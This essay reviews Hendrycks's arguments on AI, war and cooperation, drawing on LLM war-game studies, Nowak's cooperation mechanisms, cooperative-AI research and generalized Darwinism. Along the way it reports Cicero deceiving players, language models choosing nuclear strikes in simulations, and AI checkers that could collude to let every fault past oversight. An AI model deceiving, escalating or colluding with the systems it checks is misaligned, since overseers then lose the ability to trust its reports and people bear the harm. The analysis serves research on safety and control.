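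According to Hendrycks, AI may worsen the information problem because states find it hard to judge how capable a rival's systems are, and because a malfunctioning weapon can look like a deliberate attack. AI systems may also bluff. Cicero, an agent Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, misled other players. Automated armies would make such errors more dangerous by reducing what each side loses in a war. If each side would lose 10 in a war over the territory, their estimates of A's chance of winning must differ by more than 20 points to rule out a deal. If each would lose only 2, a difference of more than 4 points is enough.

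Hendrycks places inequality outside bargaining theory, because people may fight out of resentment even when fighting isn't in their interest. He argues that automation could end many shortages without ending conflict, since status would remain scarce, and that AI systems might compete for it out of social envy. His evidence is about human crime, such as the statistic that Americans with family incomes below $15,000 are three times as likely to be victims of violent crime as those above $75,000. This is better evidence about poverty than about envy, and very weak evidence about AI. His other suggestion, that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries and give people more to resent, is more plausible.

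### Whether AI could make peace easier

If wars start because rivals can't trust each other's information or promises, AI might also prevent some of them. An AI inspector could examine a country's data centres and report only whether it had broken an agreed limit, which would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that Dafoe describes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy-preserving monitoring as a research direction, along with agents that can simulate or inspect one another.

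Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob each send a program to decide for them, and each program can read the other. Alice's program stays silent if Bob's is identical to it, and otherwise confesses. If Bob sends the same program, each serves one year. If he sends any other program, hers confesses and he serves at least three. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual silence is what game theorists call a program equilibrium.

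This program is brittle, because an extra space in Bob's code would make Alice's program confess. A more flexible program could simulate the other and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. One solution is for each program to stay silent without simulating the other in a small, random share of cases. The chain of simulations then eventually ends in silence, and every program in it copies that choice. But two programs that always confess are also in equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

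Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. A large model consists of billions of learned numbers, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict its behaviour from them. Bob would also need to know that the code he reads is the code that will run, and that Alice cannot overrule it. States might refuse to show their systems because a rival could copy them or look for weaknesses.

A greater ability to commit can also make threats more credible. In the territory example, suppose A's agent can prove that it will fight unless A gets 69. B expects only 30 from war, so it accepts the remaining 31. But if B's agent has already committed to fight unless B gets 49, they go to war, although both would have been better off with a 60–40 split. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and include limits on the power to commit as a possible remedy. Like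 Hendrycks, they think aligned agents can still come into conflict.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how five language models behave in imaginary crises. In each run, copies of one model played eight nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to nuclear attack. Each model had ten runs in each of three scenarios. All five escalated at the start, and the nations built up their armies although they could have disarmed. In the scenario without an initial attack, GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in 7%. These models are now obsolete, and the researchers described some nations as having conflicting goals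 from the start.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but in two of these the game's random accidents had turned a lesser action into an all-out strike.

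The 95% figure is easy to confuse with Payne's other 95% figure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports the signalling figure. Payne's counts for each model are consistent with both figures.

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, a big enough lead wins the game, and casualties do not affect who wins. Deadlines also mattered, as GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

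In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. That order may have closed the bargaining range, because Red could no longer settle for a share.

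Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), is that the models learned from texts that cover coercion and deterrence far more than de-escalation. League and Dawson accept that they did too few runs to decide between the two explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's models chose from a menu, so the goals may not be the only reason the results differ.

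*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to testing the theory. Four models played 320 games with payoffs ranked in the same order as in Hendrycks's first-strike matrix, and any attack ended the game. War broke out in 65% of two-player games when the players did not know which round would be the last. With three players the share rose to 81%, and with a known last round it was 100%, as backward induction predicts. Letting the players exchange messages lowered it to 42.5%, although the messages were not binding. These results match the theory, but the models were probably trained on a lot of game theory, so they may be reproducing its conclusions.

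A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but an actual strike in less than 2%. They chose a nuclear option three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect the two countries' real policies. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

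Small changes in wording can matter even more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model advised a nuclear power that was already beating an opponent who could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write out all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

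GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's experiment, launched in at least 93% of runs in every English scenario in Touchent's, and chose a nuclear strike in less than 2% of its crisis answers in the one by Jensen and colleagues. Some of this gap arises because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A player with a 2% chance of striking on each of 16 turns would strike at least once in about 28% of games. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in how the experiments were set up. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

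The experiments are more useful for finding conditions under which a model fails, such as a deadline or an order to win. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can serve as stress tests but cannot show that a system is safe to rely on. Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if adding one sentence to the prompt could change the result.

People are also missing from these games. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system would be more likely to influence a launch through its advice than by making the decision itself. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI will speed up crises and overwhelm leaders with information. To measure that danger, researchers would have to put people through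 the same crisis with and without AI advisers and compare their decisions.

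## Two views on cooperation among AI agents

Making AI agents more cooperative could help prevent races and wars if these come from failures to cooperate. Hendrycks wants more cooperation among the companies and governments that control AI, but he is wary of it among the agents themselves, because they may work together at people's expense. *Cooperation*, the summary on the textbook's website, states that making AIs cooperative "is not an unalloyed good". Researchers in a field called cooperative AI want to build the skills and institutions of cooperation deliberately. They acknowledge many of the same dangers but make a different assumption about whom the agents work for.

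### Why helping needs a mechanism

Most of the theory that Hendrycks uses comes from *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006). A cooperator loses *c* so that someone else gains *b*. A defector gives no help but still accepts it. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and six cooperators and five defectors meet one another equally often, a cooperator averages 0.5 per encounter and a defector averages 1.8. The defectors therefore leave more offspring, or more imitators, until only defectors remain. They then average 0, although a population of cooperators would have averaged 2.

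Cooperation survives only if some mechanism directs the benefits towards cooperators. Nowak described five such mechanisms and reduced each to a condition on *b* and *c*. Hendrycks uses four of them, replaces the fifth with institutions, and describes how each could work against people.

### Favours and reputations

Direct reciprocity means helping someone who may later return the favour. Suppose helping costs the helper *c* and gives the recipient *b*, and let *w* be the chance, after each encounter, that the same two individuals will meet again. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate every time and expect (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets *b* once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat players therefore do better than a defector among them if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of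 meeting again must be above one third.

That minimum lets an established population of cooperators resist a few defectors. Nowak's stricter tests require *w* to exceed 0.5 for tit-for-tat to outperform defectors in an evenly split population, and 0.6 for a lone tit-for-tat player to have a better than random chance of taking over a population of defectors. Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to mistakes, since one accidental defection sets off a long series of retaliations. A more generous version forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds here.

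Hendrycks expects AI agents to trade favours, for instance by sharing resources. He worries that people will make poor partners, because an AI system could return a favour in seconds, while a person would take hours. Suppose each exchange is worth 2 units to the agent. It gains 3,600 units an hour if it trades with another AI and each exchange takes two seconds, but only 1 unit an hour if it trades with a person and each exchange takes two hours.

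An agent that could deal with only one partner at a time would never choose the person. But an agent that can deal with many at once doesn't have to choose, and the exchange with the person still adds 2. The rule *w* > *c*/*b* has no term for speed, so the worry holds only if AI agents are short of time or computing power. This is plausible, because computing costs money. But it implies only that people would have to offer enough to cover the cost of the agent's time, not that cooperation with them would stop.

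Trading favours could also break up alliances among people. Hendrycks imagines that an autonomous AI system causes a catastrophe and the world's governments agree to roll such systems back. Powerful AI systems then offer rewards to any state that shelters them. Each state that accepts makes the rollback less likely to succeed, which makes the remaining states more tempted to accept too. Coups can succeed in the same way, as opponents switch sides early to end up with the winners.

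Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. Suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and let *q* be the chance of knowing someone's record. Two cooperators get *b* − *c* each, while a defector gets *b* only when its partner doesn't know its record, so it averages *b*(1 − *q*). Cooperation can persist if *q* > *c*/*b*, and this threshold is again one third in the example. Some fish let others clean them, and they favour cleaners known for eating parasites over those that bite off mucus. People share reputations through gossip and review sites, and AI agents could keep scores on one another. The scores would need to be tied to a lasting identity, though, because *q* falls if a defector can start again under a new name.

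According to Hendrycks, agents who depend on their reputations are open to blackmail, and some may do well by seeming ruthless. The blackmail risk follows fairly directly from reputations being valuable. The benefit of seeming ruthless doesn't follow from Nowak's model, where a reputation is either good or bad and the worst anyone can do is refuse to help. A ruthless agent gains only if it can hurt those who resist, so the danger comes from its power to do harm, and its reputation only makes that power known.

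### Groups, copies and neighbours

Group selection can favor cooperation because groups of cooperators grow faster than groups of defectors, even though defectors do better within any mixed group. In Nowak's model, a group that reaches its maximum size *n* may split in two, and one of the *m* groups, chosen at random, then dies out. If groups seldom split and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, cooperation can spread when *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the helper loses. With 20 groups of up to 10 members, the threshold is 1.5, so help that gives the recipient three times what the helper loses is enough. With 20 groups of up to 100, the threshold is 6, and the same help is not enough.

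Hendrycks imagines an economy of companies run by AI agents, in which the companies whose agents work well together drive out the rest. Nowak's model suggests this would require many small companies. The simple rule assumes a large number of groups, and the fuller one replaces *m* with *m* − 2, so five companies with 1,000 agents each would need a *b*/*c* of more than 334. Migration raises the threshold further, by the average number of newcomers a group accepts during its lifetime. With 20 groups of 10, two newcomers per group raise it from 1.5 to 3.5. Agents that companies copied from one another would presumably count as newcomers.

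However, a company might run thousands of copies of a single cooperative model. The company would then have no defectors to undermine it from within, and competition between companies could favour cooperative models even if none of these thresholds were met.

The chapter's payoff table for group selection has a misprint. It lists the payoff for two cooperators as (*n* + *m*)(*b* + *c*), but Nowak has (*b* − *c*)(*n* + *m*). He adds *n* times the payoffs within groups to *m* times the payoffs between groups, and two cooperators earn *b* − *c* at both levels. With the plus sign, a population of cooperators could always keep out a few defectors, however little the cooperators' help was worth. That would contradict the rule for group selection, which Hendrycks states correctly.

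He warns that group selection may lead AI agents to see other AIs as their group and people as outsiders, just as chimpanzees cooperate readily within their own group and can be merciless to others. But group selection produces loyalty to whichever group is competing. In his example that group is a company, so its agents would have as much reason to turn on a rival company's agents as on people. AIs would form a united front only if the competing groups were AIs and humans.

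Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. It favours help when *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is relatedness (the probability of sharing a gene by descent), *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains. Relatedness is 1/2 for siblings and 1/8 for cousins, so with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. For an exact copy *r* is 1, so selection favours any help that gives the copy more than the helper loses. Hendrycks expects that AI systems may favour their back-ups and variants when they allocate computing power, much as some executives hire their unqualified children.

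He adds that AIs may become less willing to cooperate with people as the two grow more different. Kin selection does not support this, since AI systems and people share no ancestry, so *r* between them is already zero. The rule also describes what selection favours over many generations, so a newly copied AI system would not start favouring its copies just because *r* = 1.

Hammond and colleagues describe how copies of an agent could cooperate without evolution. In a single prisoner's dilemma against its own copy, an agent may reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, and so decide to cooperate. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but an AI system might follow it either way.

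Biologists disagree about whether group selection is a separate mechanism at all, and Hendrycks notes that most proposed examples are highly contested. Nowak himself pointed out that the formulas for kin selection and group selection match. If *r* equals *m*/(*m* + *n*), then *r* > *c*/*b* becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*. In *Transforming the Dilemma*, Taylor and Nowak (2007) reject the conclusion that group selection is therefore the same as kin selection, because a method of calculation that covers many cases doesn't show that kinship is the cause in all of them. For AI agents, the dispute matters less than what the formulas have in common, which is that cooperation is easier when those who help one another are more alike than agents picked at random.

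Hendrycks leaves out one mechanism, network reciprocity. If individuals deal only with their neighbours, cooperators can form clusters in which they mostly help one another, and defectors can exploit only those at the edges. In large populations where payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, cooperation can spread if the ratio of benefit to cost, *b*/*c*, is greater than *k*, the average number of neighbours. Help worth five times its cost is enough when each individual has four neighbours, but not when each has ten. Individuals don't need to remember past encounters, know reputations or recognise relatives.

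This omission matters because people who deploy AI agents can often decide which agents interact. On the open internet, an agent might deal with thousands of others, far too many for clusters to protect cooperators. Confining agents to small, stable teams would make cooperation easier, including cooperation that their owners don't want.

### An enforcer, and who restrains it

Institutions differ from Nowak's mechanisms because someone has to design them and enforce their rules. Nowak doubted that punishment alone could explain cooperation, since models of it relied on another mechanism, such as reputation or group selection, to explain why anyone bothers to punish. Hendrycks illustrates what an enforcer can do with the pacifist's dilemma, which Pinker (2011), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, used to explain the decline of violence. Your payoffs are:

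| | The other side is peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You are peaceful** | 5 | −100 |
| **You attack** | 10 | −50 |

Attacking is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Pinker then adds a Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. If it fines an aggressor 15, three times the gain from attacking a peaceful neighbour, a victory is worth −5, which is less than peace.

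The same fine would not end a war between two frightened sides, because each would get −65 from fighting, which is still better than −100 from being defeated. The penalty in a war has to be above 50 to make peace the better choice whatever the other side does. Hendrycks's version sets it at 200 for both sides, which works but also punishes self-defence. A victim would get −250 for fighting back and −100 for giving in, so a good enforcer would have to find out who started the fight.

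Hendrycks's table without a Leviathan also contains an error. It gives mutual peace, labelled "Peace + Profit", a payoff of 105, and nobody would want to attack a peaceful neighbour if peace paid that much. The number seems to come from another part of Pinker's argument, in which trade makes peace more attractive.

Pinker credits the first states with reducing violent deaths fivefold, and the spread of law enforcement in Europe with reducing homicide a further thirtyfold. He also accepts that world government has never been more than a fantasy, and that keeping the peace between countries falls to weaker third parties, such as peacekeepers and international organisations. His best evidence is therefore about citizens under a state, while the AI races that worry Hendrycks most are between states.

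Hendrycks considers an "AI Leviathan", an AI system or group of systems that would police other AI systems and counteract or domesticate the selfish ones. He reasons that people may be too weak to restrain advanced AI systems that seek dominance, and that laws do little if nobody can enforce them. He also warns that the systems inside the Leviathan might collude, or that a few of them might gather all the power, so he says its relationship with people must be "symbiotic and transparent".

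He doesn't explain how people would keep it that way, and the pacifist's dilemma doesn't help, because its Leviathan lacks the payoffs and choices that real enforcers have. Pinker observes that a government that brutalises its subjects to stay in power can do as much harm as it prevents. Citizens have some power over governments, which need their taxes, work and consent, but an AI Leviathan might need none of these. Several enforcers that watched one another would be safer than one, as long as they didn't cooperate too closely.

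### Morality as cooperation

Hendrycks also presents a theory on which these mechanisms produced human morality. According to "morality as cooperation", which Oliver Scott Curry developed, moral rules are biological and cultural solutions to the cooperation problems that our ancestors kept meeting. The chapter covers four of these:

| Problem | Solutions | Moral ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Helping relatives, avoiding inbreeding | Parental duty, family values, the incest taboo |
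| Acting together for mutual gain | Alliances, understanding other minds | Friendship, loyalty, judging people by their intentions |
| Exchange, where others may free ride | Returning favours, keeping track of reputations | Trust, gratitude, guilt, revenge, forgiveness |
| Conflict over goods | Dividing them, deferring to the first owner | Fairness, compromise, respect for property |

The main evidence is that family loyalty, fairness and respect for property appear in very different cultures. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, such as societies learning the same lessons independently.

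If the theory is right, an AI system would not acquire human morals just by becoming intelligent, because those morals solve problems it may never have had. For example, it has no children to raise, and if it could prove its commitments by showing its code, it would have less use for guilt and gratitude, which help people keep their promises. Any rules that AI agents developed among themselves might also leave people out, because norms of exchange protect those who can give something back, and people might one day have little that AI agents want.

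Language models complicate this picture because they learn from human writing, which is full of moral ideas. They may pick up these ideas without going through the history that produced them. Hammond and colleagues point out that human data can also pass on vengefulness and the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The theory also gives no reason to expect the morals to last if AI systems came under selection and the morals no longer gave them an advantage.

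### Building cooperation on purpose

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed treating cooperation as something to engineer. They argued that AI research had focused too heavily on games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Many of the field's best-known successes, in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, came in such games. Such games are rare. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Yet a rough keyword search found that about 10–15% of machine-learning citations to multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics.

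Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the four parts of the research agenda with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding, for example to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind it about debris. Commitment matters when one car will let another into its lane only if the other car won't stay there. Institutions, such as well-designed congestion charges, can improve traffic for everyone in ways that no single car could.

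Commitment can solve a prisoner's dilemma, even if only one player can commit. Suppose Alice could bind herself to stay silent if and only if Bob does. Bob would then serve one year if he stayed silent and three if he confessed, so he would stay silent, and so would she.

Institutions can be informal norms, such as tit-for-tat, or central authorities that set rules. Economists who work on mechanism design look for rules under which people do best by being honest. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values the item at 100 gains nothing by bidding 80. The lower bid would not reduce the price she pays if she wins, and she would lose the item if someone else bid 90. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could state what they want from an institution and let AI systems search for rules that achieve it. They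 warn that the resulting rules might be hard to understand, and people may value voting systems partly because they are simple.

They also argue for starting early, because cooperation depends on shared conventions, and bad ones are hard to change once many AI systems rely on them.

Dafoe and colleagues take the agents' basic preferences as given. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because it concerns whether an AI system does what the person above it wants. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems among several parties whose wishes all count. This makes the field easier to define, but it leaves out the possibility that worries Hendrycks most, that the agents will have interests of their own.

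Dafoe and colleagues devote a full section to the harms of cooperation itself. Online reputation systems help criminals trust one another, and sellers who cooperate can raise prices. An agent that understands others well also knows their weaknesses, which helps it coerce them. Cooperation also often depends on punishment, so it may be impossible to teach one without the other. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups may be a good way to train cooperative skills, although it would probably train coercion too. Hendrycks's warning about group selection is similar, but he treats such competition as a hazard rather than a possible training method.

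### When cooperation counts as a failure

Hammond and colleagues moved the field's attention from skills to failures. They sort the failures of groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate, a broad definition that includes overfishing and trade wars as well as military wars. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want.

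Miscoordination can happen without any clash of interests. American drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, while drivers following the Indian rules that Hammond and colleagues used pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but when a simulation mixed models trained on the two rules, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs. Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents can be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

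On one view, collusion is a failure because some useful arrangements, such as markets, work only if the parties don't cooperate. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the algorithms exchanging messages, so laws written for secret agreements between people may not cover it.

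Many plans for AI safety also rely on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one system checks another's work. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If the checkers are copies with the same blind spots, 10% get past both. If they collude with the system they are checking, they can let every fault through. A second checker adds very little unless it differs from the first and has no reason to help the system it checks.

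Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can contribute to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents cannot trust what others tell them | A seller cannot prove that a used car is sound, so nobody buys it |
| Network effects | Errors spread, or many agents fail together | Thousands of agents run on one model and share its faults |
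| Selection pressures | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | An agent scored against its rivals learns to hurt them |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two pricing bots on Amazon drove a biology textbook to $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make binding promises, or cannot undo them | An automatic system retaliates for an attack that never happened |
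| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Several safe models together complete a task that each would refuse |
| Multi-agent security | Attacks pass from agent to agent | A message makes each agent that reads it forward the message |

The selection row overlaps with Hendrycks's evolutionary argument. If designers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its rival, an agent that gives up 1 point to make the rival lose 3 comes out 2 points ahead. This selection favours spite, which is worse than selfishness because a selfish agent would not give up points just to harm another. This is easier to fix than it would be in nature, because designers can score agents on their own results and ignore those of their rivals.

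### Where the two views part

The two views disagree about whose interests the agents serve. A preference among AI agents for faster partners would harm people only if the agents kept the gains or if some people had no agent to represent them. For example, if one agent works for Alice and another for Bob, and the two trade 1,800 times an hour, Alice and Bob receive the gains and neither has lost a partner. Hammond and colleagues list the problem of people without agents as "agentic inequality". Agents keeping the gains is an alignment failure, which the cooperative AI agenda leaves to other researchers.

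If alignment holds, most of Hendrycks's examples of cooperation working against people become disputes, possibly serious ones, between groups of people who have AI agents on their side. If alignment fails, teaching agents to understand one another and keep their promises could make them more dangerous together than apart. Hendrycks does not assume alignment will hold, because he expects competition to change what agents want even if they start out loyal. How convincing his view is therefore depends more on his evolutionary argument than on the theory of cooperation.

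Hendrycks mostly discusses cooperation as a tendency that AI agents might evolve, while cooperative AI researchers treat it as dependent on conditions that designers can change. Nowak's rules are useful for changing those conditions because designers can apply them in reverse to prevent collusion.

Suppose AI agents check one another's work, and a checker that overlooks a fault loses 1 point while the agent that made the fault gains 3. Two agents could profitably trade such favours if the chance of meeting again were above one third. If each agent does 20 jobs and gets a random partner from a pool of 1,000 for each job, that chance is below 2%. The agents could still reward lenient checkers through reputation, so the designers would also have to hide who checked what. Neither random pairing nor anonymity would stop copies of one model from cooperating because they expect each other to reason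 alike, so the pool would need different models too. But anonymity also prevents careful checkers from earning a good reputation.

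## Whether natural selection operates outside biology

Hendrycks expects competition to change AI agents' goals because he thinks natural selection can act on the agents. He adopts generalized Darwinism, the view that selection can act on any population that meets three conditions, even if its members have no genes and aren't alive, as with tunes or software. For decades, biologists and philosophers have debated the exact conditions, and anthropologists have debated how well human culture meets them.

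### Lewontin's conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin wrote the most cited version. As Hendrycks presents it, the conditions are:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants propagate more than others.

Suppose some insects of a species are red and others brown, and birds spot the red ones more easily. The brown insects are more likely to survive and breed, and their young are mostly brown, so the species gradually turns brown.

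Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, required only a correlation between parents and offspring, which he noted could come from culture as well as from genes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share. Lewontin also described experiments in which RNA molecules evolved in a test tube with an enzyme to copy them but no cells. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original RNA would increase about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes.

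Retention doesn't require exact copies. According to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), offspring need only resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist, found a way to split any change in a population's average into two parts:

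Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here *z* is an individual's score on some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the average score over one generation. Relative fitness, *ω*, is an individual's number of successors divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(ω, z), is the average of *ω* times *z*, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high scorers tend to leave more successors. The last term is the average difference in score between individuals and their successors, weighted by each individual's number of successors. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance term selection and the last term transmission. Transmission covers every change that doesn't come from some individuals leaving more successors than others.

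Suppose three AI assistants each have 1,000 installed copies, and *z* measures from 0 to 10 how much an assistant flatters its users. A year later, customers have installed the next versions in different numbers, and C's developer has toned its flattery down:

| Assistant | Flattery now (*z*) | Copies of next version | Relative fitness (*ω*) | Flattery of next version | Change (Δ*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
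| A | 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 7 | −1 |

The average flattery score is now 5 and the average fitness is 1. The average of *ω* times *z* is (1 + 5 + 12)/3 = 6, so the selection term is 6 − 5 = 1. The transmission term is (0 + 0 − 1.5)/3 = −0.5. The average flattery score therefore rises by 0.5, to 5.5. Counting the new copies directly gives the same answer, since (1,000 × 2 + 2,000 × 5 + 3,000 × 7)/6,000 = 5.5.

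The example also shows why selection needs retention. If the developers had ignored their old versions and all three new ones scored 5, the changes would have been +3, 0 and −3. The transmission term would then be −1, which would cancel the effect of selection.

### From words to machines

Darwin applied selection to language. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that the survival of "certain favoured words in the struggle for existence is natural selection". In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to knowledge in general. He argued that people learn by blind variation and selective retention, trying things without knowing which will work and keeping those that do.

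Richard Dawkins proposed the meme as a unit of cultural selection in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). A meme is a piece of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that spreads by imitation. Hendrycks gives the example of an 18th-century French melody that English speakers now know as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", while most songs of its time have disappeared. A meme can spread because it is catchy, even if it doesn't benefit the people who pass it on. Hendrycks makes the same point about sensational headlines, which editors imitate because readers click on them.

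In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose results depend on its logical steps rather than on the material that carries them out. Long division gives the same answer in pencil or chalk, and selection should likewise work on any things that vary, copy themselves and differ in how many copies they make.

The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen applied Darwinian principles to companies in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). On their account, companies compete, and a company's routines, such as its way of training staff or handling complaints, can spread because the company grows or because other companies adopt them. They regard Darwinian principles as a framework that other theories have to fill in, for instance by explaining why customers prefer one company to another.

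Susan Blackmore went furthest in applying natural selection to machines. In *The Meme Machine* (1999), she argued that memes shaped the human mind. She later proposed that machines which copy, vary and select information without people would produce a third kind of replicator, after genes and memes.

The most developed theory of cultural evolution draws less on the idea of memes. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and later Joseph Henrich adapted the mathematics of population genetics to how people learn. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (2015) that these models let people learn from peers and unrelated elders as well as parents. People may also prefer to copy the majority or someone with high status, which has no clear parallel in genetics. Henrich, Boyd and Richerson argue in *Five Misunderstandings About Cultural Evolution* (2008) that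 culture can build up complex adaptations without gene-like replicators.

### Whether the conditions are sufficient

Hendrycks calls the three conditions "necessary and sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. Lewontin made the same claim in 1985, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. Godfrey-Smith disagrees and gives counterexamples.

One of them, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandon, is a population in which the richest people have the most children and richer parents have richer children, but many children end up a little poorer than their parents. In the numerical version, with 12 people, this exactly offsets the extra children of the rich, so the distribution of wealth stays the same. Similarly, if C's developer cut its flattery by 2 points instead of 1, the transmission term would be −1, and the three assistants' average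 flattery would stay at 5 even though all three conditions held.

Another counterexample has six individuals, three short and three tall. One of the tall ones has seven offspring and the others have one each. Tall parents have taller offspring on average, but the seven are a mixture of tall and short, and the average height doesn't change. Knowing that most products resemble their predecessors is therefore not enough, because the most popular product may be the one whose developer changes it most.

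The selection term can also be positive for a trait that spread only by chance or by association with something else. Suppose C's maker also sells phones and installs C on every one. The selection term for flattery would still be 1, although flattery did not contribute to C's success. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal requirement. In his revised summary, evolution by natural selection is change due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction. On this definition, if the most widely used AI systems share a bad trait, selection favoured that trait only if it helped them spread.

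These examples don't refute generalized Darwinism. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection can act on culture, and he considers the conditions a useful approximation. He also says that some of his examples are special because two opposite tendencies cancel exactly. In AI, though, partial cancellation seems quite likely, since a developer who notices a bad trait spreading can reduce it in the next version.

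### What the Price equation can predict

Hendrycks also says that the Price equation lets us predict how a trait will change when the conditions hold, though he acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the trait helps anyone propagate. His claim overstates what the equation can do. The equation is an identity, so it follows from the definitions of its terms and is true of any change. To calculate the rise of 0.5 in the example, we had to know how many copies each new version had and how much it flattered people. We could have calculated the new average directly from that information.

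If the assistants don't change again the following year and their copies multiply by 1, 2 and 3 as before, average flattery rises from 5.5 to about 6.1. If users get tired of flattery and the rates reverse, it falls to 4.7. The equation is true in both cases, so forecasting the change requires some theory of what users will want.

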